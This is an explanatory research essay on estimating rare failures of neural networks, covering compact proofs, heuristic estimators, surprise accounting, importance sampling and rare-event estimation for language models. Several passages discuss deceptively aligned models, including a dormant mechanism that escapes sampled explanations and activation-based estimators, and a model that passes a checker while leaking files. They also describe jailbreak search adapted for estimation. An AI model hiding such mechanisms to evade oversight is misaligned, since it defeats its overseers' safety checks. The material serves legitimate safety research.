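Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 networks to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each is a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, but with a single layer and about 8,300 weights. Each network saw fewer than 2.5% of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences in training. The trained networks are right on 99.92% of all sequences on average, which leaves about 13,000 failures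 per network. Nobody could therefore prove that such a network is right on every input, so the proofs give a lower bound on its accuracy instead.

### How the network works and how the proofs use it

The network divides its attention among the numbers in the sequence, and each increase of 1 multiplies a number's share by about 3.4. In the sequence 50, 31, 7, 20, the 50 gets more than ten billion times the attention of the 31. Each number then adds to the scores of the 64 possible answers in proportion to its share, mostly to its own score, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score. Most of the difficulty comes from numbers close to the largest, since a 49 would get nearly a third as much attention as the 50. The network also copies numbers below about 7 unreliably, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000.

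Gross and colleagues worked this out from the weights, then asked whether knowing it makes proofs shorter. Each of their proofs combines a theorem that a certain program never overstates accuracy, whatever weights it receives, with a run of that program on a particular network. The run makes up most of the proof, so they use the number of arithmetic operations in it as the proof's length.

The simplest program tries all 16.8 million sequences, which takes about a trillion operations and gives the exact accuracy. A shorter proof, called cubic, uses the fact that the scores are weighted averages. In the earlier example, 50, 31, 7, 20, the last number is treated separately because the network answers from the last position. If the network is right on 50, 31, 31, 20 and on 50, 7, 7, 20, with the first three numbers in any order, it must also be right on the original sequence. The program therefore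 needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. On average, this proves an accuracy of at least 95.3% with about one thirty-thousandth of the operations.

Another hundred strategies avoid going through all the triples by taking the worst case for different parts of the network separately, even if no single sequence could produce all those worst cases at once. The tightest kind proves an accuracy of 70.2% with about two million operations. For sequences of five numbers, one strategy proves an accuracy of 65%, but a variant that treats the errors more crudely proves only that the network is right on about 50 sequences out of a billion.

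The table gives the averages that Gross and colleagues report. For more than four numbers, they estimated the actual accuracy by sampling.

| Numbers in sequence | Operations to try every sequence | Operations in cubic proof | Actual accuracy | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10¹² | 3 × 10⁷ | 99.9% | 95.3% | 70.2% |
| 5 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 7 × 10⁷ | 99.9% | 94.1% | 70.5% |
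| 10 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10⁸ | 99.9% | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 4 × 10⁴⁴ | 5 × 10⁸ | 99.5% | 88.4% | 56.1% |

With twenty numbers, trying every sequence would take about 10²¹ times the computation used to train GPT-3, while the cubic proof takes less than two minutes.

The cubic bound is weak evidence about rare failures, though. For four numbers, it allows failure on up to 4.7% of sequences, nearly sixty times the true rate. If some inputs can be 22 times as likely in use as under uniform sampling, the network could fail every time and still satisfy the bound. But the program certifies sequences in groups, so the proof also identifies particular sequences on which the network is certainly right, whoever chooses them. An estimate of average accuracy doesn't guarantee that the network is right on any particular input.

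The theorems also cover only exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers. Gross and colleagues left it to future work to prove that the rounding makes little difference.

### Why the bounds are loose

Much of the looseness comes from parts of the network that look like noise. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues separated out the regular patterns in each matrix, leaving four matrices of small numbers with no visible pattern. In the network they examined most closely, the product of these four leftover matrices changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. The scores of 0 and 63 differ by about 440, so the noise hardly matters.

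Multiplying the leftover matrices together takes too many operations for a very short proof. It can instead use the size of each matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and assume the worst case, in which every error reinforces the next. The sizes are a little over 10, 4, 4 and 10. Their product is 1,932, which gives a bound of 2,732 on the change. With an error term that large, the proof can't even show that the network attends more to 63 than to 0.

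Suppose we treat the leftovers as independent random matrices instead. Most of the terms then cancel, and each of the three multiplications typically divides the size by √32, because 32 is the dimension the matrices share. The expected size of the product is

$$\frac{1932}{32^{3/2}} \approx 10.7,$$

and the true size is about 12. If we also assume that the entries are scattered like ordinary random noise, the largest change in a score difference should be a little over 1, compared with the true 1.85. This guess is some 40% too low, which is the unsafe direction, but the bound is too high by a factor of nearly 1,500.

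This problem is why the Alignment Research Center considers proofs about large networks unworkable. It adds that a lack of structure is also hard to prove. A proof that exactly a tenth of the digits of π are 0 in the long run would have to rule out every pattern that could change that proportion, and no mathematician knows how to do this. The Center gives a similar example from an image network, in which a neuron that detects curves feeds a second curve detector in a later layer. Proving that the second neuron responds to curves would require showing that no other neuron cancels the signal. Researchers normally assume that no neuron does this unless someone has found one.

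Gross and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that the difficulties with proofs come from difficulties in understanding networks, so a loose bound points to something researchers have missed. Some of their results support this. For proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be tighter when the network fit the simple account of attention more closely. A better way of combining the four leftover matrices also cut the bound on the change from 2,732 to 5.67, though it took more operations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of networks for accuracy and simplicity.

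The disagreement is about whether the unexplained remainder has any structure to understand. If it does, better interpretability will tighten the bounds, but if it is just noise, a proof has to be either long or loose. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why noise doesn't build up from layer to layer, and they suggest heuristic guarantees about the typical case as a possible alternative.

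### The heuristic estimate

Gabriel Wu produced such an estimate in *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) while visiting the Alignment Research Center. Like the estimate for the five-variable logic puzzle, it treats quantities as independent by default. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) calls this the presumption of independence. Wu's network has the same design but reads ten different numbers. He measured the average probability that the network gives to the right answer.

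The estimator takes each possible largest number in turn and follows the calculation from attention to answer. It represents each uncertain quantity by ten values, which are the averages of the lowest tenth of its distribution, the next tenth, and so on. It can work out the distributions of the attention scores almost exactly. To calculate the shares of attention, which depend on all ten scores together, it treats the scores as independent. It also treats a number's share of attention as independent of what the network copies from that number. But both depend on the number itself, since a close runner-up gets more attention and also pushes the output toward a wrong answer. Ignoring this link probably makes the network look better than it is, though Wu doesn't trace the errors to particular steps.

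The calculation takes about three seconds and estimates that the network puts a probability of 0.99992 on the right answer. The true value is 0.99990, so the estimated probability on wrong answers is 0.008%, compared with a true figure of about 0.010%. The cubic proof for ten numbers, which uses a slightly different measure, shows only that the error is at most 8.6%. Wu's reasoning roughly follows the cubic proof, so most of the improvement comes from approximating the error terms that the proof bounds.

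Wu also made 100 altered versions of the network by adding random noise to every weight. The estimates for these were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Using more than ten values per quantity consistently lowered the estimate, so the coarse averaging seems to account for part of the excess. Such averaging would be a serious fault in an estimator of catastrophes, because a dangerous level that a quantity reaches once in a million cases would not show up in the average of its top tenth.

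### Errors in either direction

A proved bound may be too loose to use, but it can't be on the wrong side of the true value if the theorem and the program are correct. An estimate can err in either direction and by any amount. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, gives the example of counting valid Sudoku grids.

Each of the nine 3 × 3 boxes in a Sudoku grid must contain the digits 1 to 9, so there are (9!)⁹ ways to fill the boxes. If the boxes are filled this way at random, any given row or column contains every digit with probability 0.0028. Treating the nine rows and nine columns as independent gives an estimate of about 15,000 valid grids, but the true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

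The estimate is so low because it imposes 18 conditions when only 12 are needed. Each digit appears three times in any three boxes in a line, so if two of the three rows through those boxes are right, the third must be right as well. The same is true of columns. Imposing only the 12 conditions raises the estimate to 3 × 10¹⁹. If we count exactly the ways to fill three boxes in a line, and assume independence only between the six lines of boxes, the estimate comes within 1% of the truth.

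If valid grids were the inputs that made some system act catastrophically, the first estimate would have understated the risk by a factor of more than 10¹⁷, and nothing in the calculation would have revealed the error. Anyone who relies on an estimate therefore needs a separate way to judge whether it still leaves out important structure.

### Surprise accounting

The method that the Alignment Research Center proposes for this is surprise accounting. It measures in bits how surprising a fact remains once we have an explanation. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a single coin toss. The total has two parts:

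Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the fact given the explanation.

The first part counts how many times something in the explanation had to work out for no apparent reason.

The Alignment Research Center illustrates the method with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves each combine all eight inputs through a tree of seven gates, and a final gate joins the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible input settings.

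With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could as easily have been FALSE, so the total is 256 bits.

A first explanation is that the final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three of its four possible input combinations. Specifying this adds 1 bit to the total, since the gate could have been an AND. Each TRUE output then has log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise, so the total falls to 1 + 256 × 0.415 ≈ 107.25 bits.

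The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Where the eight inputs enter, one half of the circuit has a NOT wherever the other half has none. At the seven later connections, the two halves match. Specifying these 15 coincidences takes 15 bits. Because of them, corresponding signals in the two halves tend to disagree. If we assume the AND and OR gates are random, the correlation is −1 at the inputs and shrinks by half at each layer. By the final gate it is −1/8, which raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. The total is now 16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits. The 15 extra bits reduce the other term by just over 15 bits, so the total has hardly changed.

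Finally, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. Stating this takes another 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, the bottom half is therefore the negation of the top half. A statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise remains about the output, and the total is 23 bits.

Until that last step, the explanation implied a 22% chance of FALSE on a random input, when the true chance is zero. The remaining 91 bits of surprise were a sign that it was missing something important. The total is now 23 bits. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random, then set 15 NOT positions, 7 gates and the final gate to produce the result. The explanation accounts for all 23 of these binary choices. When the total matches the amount of selection behind a behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

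In a trained network, the selection comes from training, and the number of weights roughly limits how much selection can have occurred. Wu has not done the full accounting for his estimator, but he strongly suspects that its total would exceed the limit for the network's roughly 8,500 weights, even though the estimator's answer is accurate.

A low total doesn't prove an explanation correct, and the method only applies to behaviour someone already knows about. In the example, that knowledge came from trying every input. For a large network it would have to come from sampling, and researchers would hope that the best explanation of the sampled behaviour also covers the inputs they didn't sample. For instance, if we knew only that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs, the 23-bit explanation would probably still be the best one, and it implies that the circuit outputs TRUE on all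 of them.

The hope fails if the network contains a separate mechanism that stays idle in every sample. An explanation that omits this mechanism accounts for the samples just as well, and its total is lower because it is simpler. A deceptively aligned model might contain such a mechanism. This is one reason the Alignment Research Center wants to track structure during training.

### What formal verification can do in 2026

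The Center gave its verdict on proofs in 2024, and finding proofs has since become much easier. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the AI model Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The proof runs to 13 million lines, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. AI suits this work because its errors do little harm. Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025) that a small checking program rejects any invalid proof, and the AI then has to try again.

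In October 2026 the same approach was applied to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who are listed first on the paper containing the largest-number proofs, took part. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines.

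EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 test programs built on the libraries exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover all inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a particular processor type and of the Linux operating system. These are worst-case claims that testing could not establish, because there are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs.

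Proofs about neural networks have not had comparable success. Most concern local robustness, meaning small changes to one given input don't change the output. Proofs about a network's behaviour on all inputs, like those of Gross and colleagues, have dealt with small networks trained on artificial tasks. The transformers Gross and colleagues studied lacked some standard components of language models.

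Ordinary code is easier to verify than a trained network, partly because programmers have reasons for what they write. If a program never reads past the end of a file, usually somebody added a check to prevent it, and a proof can follow the same reasoning one function at a time. If the property is false, there is a bug to fix, and Claude found some bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A trained network isn't divided into parts with separate guarantees, and nobody can simply fix the errors that the average largest-number network makes on 13,000 sequences. AI systems may well find better proof strategies for networks than the 102 that people devised in 2024. But they can't prove a false claim, and a short, tight proof may not exist if the obstacle is unstructured noise.

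The other advantage of ordinary code is a written specification. "No memory error" has an exact meaning once someone has described the processor mathematically, but "never catastrophic" has no exact meaning. Whether advice leads to disaster depends on who follows it and what happens next, and no one has yet built the catastrophe detector needed to determine this.

A probability estimate has this problem too. The Alignment Research Center says its own plan needs a mathematically defined function that scores outputs or states of the world, though the function may be too slow to run in practice.

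Where a specification does exist, it may be unnecessary to prove anything about the network. The AI can instead write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification, which is what Kleppmann would like to see for AI-written code. A reliable checker's result doesn't depend on the AI's aims, so even a deceptively aligned model couldn't get a program accepted if it broke the specification. The model could still do harm that the specification doesn't rule out, for example by writing a program that has no memory errors but sends its user's private files to a stranger.

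## Rare outputs of language models: estimates checked against counts

A language model has too many possible inputs to try them all, but if the model is small enough, researchers can run billions of random inputs and count how often a rare output appears. The count gives them a good measurement of the true probability, which they can compare with the estimate from a method that needs much less computation.

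Wu and Hilton set up the test that later work builds on. They used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. Given an input, each model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and outputs the token with the highest logit. The input fully determines the output, so the only thing to estimate is how often a random input leads to a particular target token.

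The inputs came from eight distributions over strings of 21 to 34 tokens, such as hexadecimal digits, Python code ending in a colon, English words, and capital letters after "He screamed:". Each token was independent of the others, so most strings were gibberish. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and kept the other four for a final test.

The researchers ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution and counted the outputs. From the tokens that appeared with a frequency between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, they picked up to 256 at random as targets. Each estimation method could then use roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. Plain sampling is nearly useless with that many runs, since even a target with a frequency of $10^{-5}$ would appear only 0.66 times on average.

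### Searching for inputs and correcting for the search

Two of the four methods use importance sampling. They draw n inputs from a distribution G that makes the target t much more common than D does, then compute

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{D(x_i)}{G(x_i)}\,[M(x_i)=t].$$

The bracket is 1 if the model outputs t and 0 otherwise. An input that leads to t and is a million times more likely under G than under D counts as a millionth of a hit. Choosing G is difficult, but the estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is exactly the true probability p, as long as G gives some probability to every input that leads to t.

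Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling chooses a separate distribution for each position in the string. It runs a batch of 256 inputs and computes gradients to approximate how much each possible token in each position would raise the target's logit. It then makes the helpful tokens more likely and draws another batch, repeating this for a total of 256 batches. Because it treats the positions separately, it can't represent cases where two tokens matter only in combination, such as a target that appears only when the last two tokens are the same.

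Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling can find such combinations because it takes a random walk through whole inputs. At each step, it picks a position, uses the gradient to suggest a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that keeps the walk mostly among inputs with a high target logit. Wu and Hilton adapted the method from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. They point out that any red-teaming search can become an importance sampler if the tester can calculate D(x)/G(x).

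Both methods need the model's internals to compute gradients, but they use the gradients only to choose which inputs to sample. The estimate is a weighted count of the sampled inputs that produced the target. If no sampled input produces it, the estimate is zero.

### Extrapolating from activations

The other two methods don't need an input that produces the target. They run the model on 65,536 ordinary inputs and record its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. They then fit a distribution to these numbers and work out how much of its probability falls on activations that would make the model output the target. Wu and Hilton call this activation extrapolation.

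The simpler version, Gaussian Logit Difference, looks at how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit. If the shortfall averages 12 with a standard deviation of 2, a shortfall of zero is six standard deviations away, and a bell curve puts the chance of that at about $10^{-9}$. (The formula that Wu and Hilton used is a little more flexible, with constants fitted to the true probabilities.)

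Quadratic Logit Decomposition rescales the 512 activations from which the model computes its logits so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread out. It then finds the smallest departure from the average that would produce the target, and splits each recorded activation vector into a part along that direction and a remainder. If the two parts are independent, any first part can be combined with any remainder, so 65,536 recorded vectors yield 65,536² (about 4.3 billion) synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of synthetic vectors that would produce the target.

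Suppose the target requires both parts to take unusual values, and each part does so on one input in 10,000. The sample will contain about 6.5 unusual examples of each part, but probably no input with both. Recombining the parts gives 4.3 billion synthetic vectors, of which about 6.5 × 6.5 ≈ 43 are hits, so the estimated probability is $10^{-8}$.

This relies on the presumption of independence, which can make the estimate too high or too low. The true probability is zero if the two parts are never unusual on the same input, and well above $10^{-8}$ if they tend to be unusual together. The rescaling removes correlations, but the parts can still depend on each other in other ways. If the target depends on only one of the parts, recombining them is no better than plain sampling.

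### How the scoring rule changed the ranking

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1,$$

which is zero for a perfect estimate. Being ten times too high costs 1.4, and being ten times too low costs 6.7. An estimate of zero costs infinity, and importance sampling often returns zero. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula, $a\hat p^{\,c} + b$, whose three constants they chose to make the loss as small as possible. To guard against overfitting, they scored each target with constants fitted to the other targets.

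After this adjustment, importance sampling did best on average at every model size. Both families beat the best single guess for all targets, which stood in for naive sampling. On the four-layer model, the random walk had an average loss of 1.48, the same as an estimator that was always 3.8 times too low or always 11 times too high. The single guess had a loss of 2.62, equivalent to always being 5.3 times too low or always 36 times too high.

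The best method varied between distributions. The random walk beat the token-by-token search on one kind of prompt (0.55 against 2.30, where lower is better), but the token-by-token search did better on Spanish text. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) improved with more samples but levelled off at a worse score than importance sampling, so the independence assumption must have been the main source of its errors. QLD's lead over the single guess was smaller on the four-layer model (0.46) than on the one-layer model (0.80).

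There is a problem with the adjustment, which Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out. It uses the true probabilities, and in practice nobody would have those. They propose a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero, so that raw estimates can be scored:

$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_{p}^{\hat p} \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

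The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. At α = 1.5 the two are almost equally bad, and a tenfold error in either direction gives a loss of about 3. If the true probability is $10^{-7}$, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 330. At α = 2 the loss is nearly the Itakura–Saito loss. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the code for Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which improved its estimates.

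The table gives average losses on the four-layer model. The adjusted losses come from Wu and Hilton's experiment and the raw losses come from Parulekar and Liu's, so only numbers in the same column are comparable. The last row shows a new method from Parulekar and Liu.

| Method | What the estimate rests on | Adjusted loss | Raw loss, α = 1.5 | Raw loss, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single guess for all targets | Nothing | 2.62 | – | – |
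| Gaussian Logit Difference | Logits | 2.48 | – | – |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | Activations | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| Token-by-token search | Inputs found | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| Random-walk search | Inputs found | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| Multilevel splitting | Activations | – | 28 | 4,547 |

Without the adjustment, the two importance-sampling methods drop from first place to last, because they so often return zero for the rarest targets.

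Multilevel splitting breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. Parulekar and Liu start with 2,000 activation vectors from ordinary inputs and score each by how close the target's logit is to the highest logit. They keep the top 40% and copy these until there are 2,000 again. Then they move each copy at random, following a distribution fitted to ordinary activations and rejecting any move that drops the score below the cut-off. They repeat the cycle until the target's logit is the highest, then multiply the surviving fractions together to estimate the probability. Estimating a probability of $10^{-9}$ takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4²³ ≈ 7 × $10^{-10}$. Like Quadratic Logit Decomposition, the method uses the model's internals, but only those just before the output. Some of the vectors it produces may not correspond to any actual input.

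At α = 1.5 splitting has the lowest loss, 28, but that is still a poor score. An estimator that was about 250 times too high on every target would get the same loss. At α = 2 Quadratic Logit Decomposition does better because it tends to overestimate, which is the safer mistake, but it doesn't do so reliably. Nearly all of its average loss of 857 comes from the hexadecimal strings, and since this rule penalizes overestimates only lightly, some of its estimates there must have been far too low.

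The true probabilities are uncertain too, because they are measured by counting. A token with probability $10^{-9}$ appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its count has a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the targets with the lowest counts, splitting no longer consistently beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition at α = 1.5.

### Rare replies to a fixed prompt

A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a harmless reply a thousand times and a harmful one the next time. Several methods from 2026 estimate how often a given prompt gets a harmful reply.

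Angell and colleagues sample from an unsafe version of the model, which they make by adding the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless examples to its activations as it generates text. They can mix this version with the original, or switch to the original after the first few tokens, and they choose the settings that keep the correction factors steady. This method uses the model's internals to produce harmful replies, but the estimate is still a weighted count of those replies.

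Across 313 harmful requests, the estimates from 1,000 samples mostly agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary replies. But the comparison excluded requests with a count of zero, and the method also estimates rates too low for such counts to check. When asked for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the model Phi-4 had an estimated 5 × $10^{-12}$ chance of giving a harmful reply. For a reworded version of the same request, the estimate was 1.5 × $10^{-3}$, 300 million times higher. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was exactly zero on the original wording and 14% on a rewording. Nobody designed the rewordings as attacks, so even ordinary variation in phrasing can be a large distribution shift.

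Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change the model's weights instead. Their method needs no initial examples of the rare event. It trains a copy of the model to raise some related quantity, such as the probability of a target word at each step, and penalizes the copy for drifting too far from the original. They tested it on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights. For events rarer than $10^{-7}$ on the smaller model, 128 samples from the trained copy gave estimates within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of runs, averaged over events. For single-word events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the compute used for training.

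To check estimates this small, Yang and colleagues mostly chose events of the form "this word appears somewhere in the reply". At each step of an ordinary reply, the model computes the probability that the word comes next. Adding up these probabilities until the word appears, and averaging the totals over many replies, estimates the probability of the event even if the word never appears in them. For the rarest events, the standard error was only about 1%, whereas plain counting would need around $10^{11}$ replies to get a 10% error. No such shortcut exists for an event like "the reply helps someone commit fraud".

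*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a random walk over whole replies that favours replies with an extreme score. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on their own events, it found no examples of events with probability below about $10^{-5}$.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged but sample from it differently. They generate many replies at once and pause at intervals to copy some and drop others. Suppose there are 100 half-written replies, each with a weight of 0.01, and two look as though they may turn toxic. The method might make 50 copies from those two and keep 50 of the other 98. The 50 copies share the two replies' original weight of 0.02, so each has a weight of 0.0004. If one of them turns toxic, it adds 0.0004 to the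 estimate instead of 0.01.

Liu and colleagues group the drafts by the model's activations early in a reply, and by a toxicity classifier's score later on. The activations affect only how effort is divided among the drafts. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased whatever the grouping, so a bad grouping makes it noisier but doesn't shift its average.

For one story prompt, plain sampling of about a million replies put the chance of a toxic continuation at 1.24 × $10^{-5}$. Estimates from one of the better groupings averaged 1.29 × $10^{-5}$ and needed about half as many samples as plain sampling for the same precision. Grouping by the classifier's score throughout was less efficient than plain sampling. For three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, the counted rates were all above one in a thousand. The average estimates were 14% to 26% away from those rates, while Angell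 and colleagues' method was off by 31% to 129% with the same number of samples.

### Unbiased but usually too low

An unbiased estimate is right on average but can still be far off most of the time. Suppose a model uses a forbidden word in a list with probability $10^{-9}$ and in a quotation with probability $9 \times 10^{-9}$, so the true total is $10^{-8}$. A tester builds an unsafe version that uses the word in a list in half its replies, but in a quotation in only one reply in a million.

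In 1,000 samples from the unsafe version, about 500 contain the word in a list. Each counts as $10^{-9}$/0.5 = 2 × $10^{-9}$ of a hit, so the estimate is 500 × 2 × $10^{-9}$/1,000 = $10^{-9}$, a tenth of the true probability of $10^{-8}$. About one run in a thousand also includes a quotation, which counts as 9 × $10^{-9}$/$10^{-6}$ = 0.009 of a hit and raises the estimate to 9 × $10^{-6}$, or 900 times the true probability. The average over all runs is exactly $10^{-8}$, but about 999 runs in 1,000 give an estimate near $10^{-9}$.

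Nothing in those 999 runs would alert the tester. They contain hundreds of examples of the word, all with the same weight, and repeated runs typically agree to within about 3%. The usual check, effective sample size, measures how unequal the observed weights are, and it would give an excellent result here. Yang and colleagues warn about this problem, which arises because a route that the sampler misses can't affect the weights that the tester sees. If the unsafe version never used the word in a quotation, the estimate would be biased, and extra samples wouldn't help.

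Something similar happened in Liu and colleagues' experiments when they grouped the half-written replies at random. The estimate was zero in 91.2% of runs, but the average over all runs was 2.14 × $10^{-5}$, somewhat above the counted probability. The few runs that found a toxic reply must have averaged about 2.4 × $10^{-4}$, about 20 times the counted probability.

They also produced the missed-route problem on purpose by lowering the toxicity threshold after sampling, so that more replies counted as toxic, and recalculating the estimates from the same samples. Methods that had focused sampling on the original, narrower event gave estimates about 60% too low at the lowest threshold. The better versions of weighted ensemble sampling stayed within about 2% because they had kept some replies of every kind.

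Importance sampling is therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate that can't be negative will exceed 100 times the true value at most 1% of the time. An estimate of $10^{-6}$ is good evidence that the true probability is at least $10^{-8}$, and the tester will also have examples of the model producing the output. A safety claim requires a limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true value, and no similar rule provides one.

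### Below the range of counting

The accuracy of all these methods has been tested only down to probabilities of about $10^{-9}$. In the earlier example of a system that answers a billion requests, an acceptable risk per input was $10^{-15}$. At that rate, Wu and Hilton would have needed a million times their 4.3 billion runs to expect even four hits. For probabilities too small to check by counting, people have to assume that a method's errors don't grow as events become rarer.

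One of Parulekar and Liu's tests suggests that this is a risky assumption. Their splitting method fits a distribution to ordinary activations, and they must choose how quickly its tails fall off. On the hexadecimal strings, one of 12 estimates was at least 1,000 times too low with the tails they normally use, compared with 11 of 12 with the thinner tails of a bell curve. The two curves look alike near the centre, where almost all the data lie, but a value above 6 has a probability of about one in a billion under the standard bell curve and about one in 1,100 under their usual distribution. Comparing the estimates with the true probabilities was the only way to tell which choice was better, and those probabilities wouldn't be available for a rarer event.

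Repeating a splitting estimate doesn't reveal its error. Parulekar and Liu ran splitting five times on each of 264 targets, and the five estimates for a target were usually close together even when they were far from the truth. Differences between runs explained at most 1.2% of the variation in the errors. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

Wu and Hilton still hope for better methods that use activations, because search can't work in some cases. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. No feasible search will find an input that gives a particular code, so importance sampling returns zero. Treating the codes as random gives a sensible estimate of about $10^{-77}$ for each one. An activation-based method would also provide a new kind of training target, whereas training against an importance-sampling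 estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training.

The existing activation methods only partly fulfil this hope. They record last-layer activations on ordinary inputs and assume that rare cases follow the same pattern. If a deceptively aligned model has a mechanism that stays inactive on all 65,536 of these inputs, the recorded activations do not show it. The mechanism would still be in the weights of the earlier layers, which these methods use only to run the model.

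## Random neural networks: estimates that beat sampling on average

An estimator can make use of the early layers by starting from the distribution of the inputs and using the weights to calculate how each layer changes it. Wu and colleagues do this without running the network on any inputs. Their method works for networks with random weights, which is how networks start training.

The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network. Each layer receives n numbers, where n is the network's width, computes n weighted sums of them, and replaces every negative sum with zero (the ReLU operation). The inputs are independent draws from a standard bell curve. The goal is to estimate each output's average over all inputs for one particular set of weights.

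The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which the Center expects to be much harder, would update the estimator each time training changes the weights.

### Following a distribution through the layers

The simplest useful version of the method tracks the mean of every neuron and the covariance of every pair. For example, a tiny network with two inputs might compute ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) in its first layer and ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)) in the single neuron of its second layer.

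Each input has mean 0 and variance 1. After the first ReLU, each neuron has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. These figures are exact because the inputs follow a bell curve. The difference between the two neurons then has mean 0 and variance 0.682, which is also exact.

At the second ReLU, the algorithm treats the difference as a bell curve with the right mean and variance. This is only an approximation, because the difference is exactly zero a quarter of the time. The ReLU of a bell-curve variable with that mean and variance averages 0.399 × √0.682 ≈ 0.329. The true average is 0.282, so the estimate is 17% too high.

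This estimate becomes much more accurate as the network gets wider. Suppose the second-layer neuron adds up m such differences, from 2m first-layer neurons, and divides the total by √m. Its mean and variance before the ReLU don't change, so the estimate is still 0.329. The distribution of a sum of many independent terms is close to a bell curve, so for large m the estimate is too high by only about 0.0165/m. With 256 first-layer neurons, the error is 0.00013. Sampling would need about 14 million runs to get a typical error that small.

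Means and covariances are the first two orders of a family of statistics called cumulants. The third order measures skew and the fourth measures how heavy the tails are, for single neurons and for groups. A bell curve's cumulants are all zero above the second order, so tracking the higher orders corrects the bell-curve guess. In the tiny network, the third-order cumulant is zero by symmetry, and including the fourth lowers the estimate from 0.329 to 0.313. The full method, cumulant propagation, tracks cumulants up to some order K through every layer.

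The algorithm also uses shortcuts that only work in wide networks. If two neurons have mean 0 and variance 1 before the ReLU, it estimates their covariance after the ReLU as a quarter of the covariance before it. For a covariance of 0.6, it gives 0.15, but the exact figure is 0.18. In a random network of width 256, two different neurons typically have a covariance nearer 0.06, and the shortcut is off by only 2%. A neuron's variance doesn't shrink with width, so the algorithm computes variances separately and exactly. When Wu and colleagues removed this refinement and a related one, the error stopped shrinking with width and the method did worse than sampling.

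### The theorem and its average over networks

Let ε be the typical error we are willing to accept, in units where a single run of the network has a standard deviation of about 1. Sampling needs 1/ε² runs, and each run takes about n² operations when the number of layers is fixed, so the total is about n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that there is an estimator G with

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\big(G(\theta,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_{x}[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2\Big] = O(\varepsilon^2)$$

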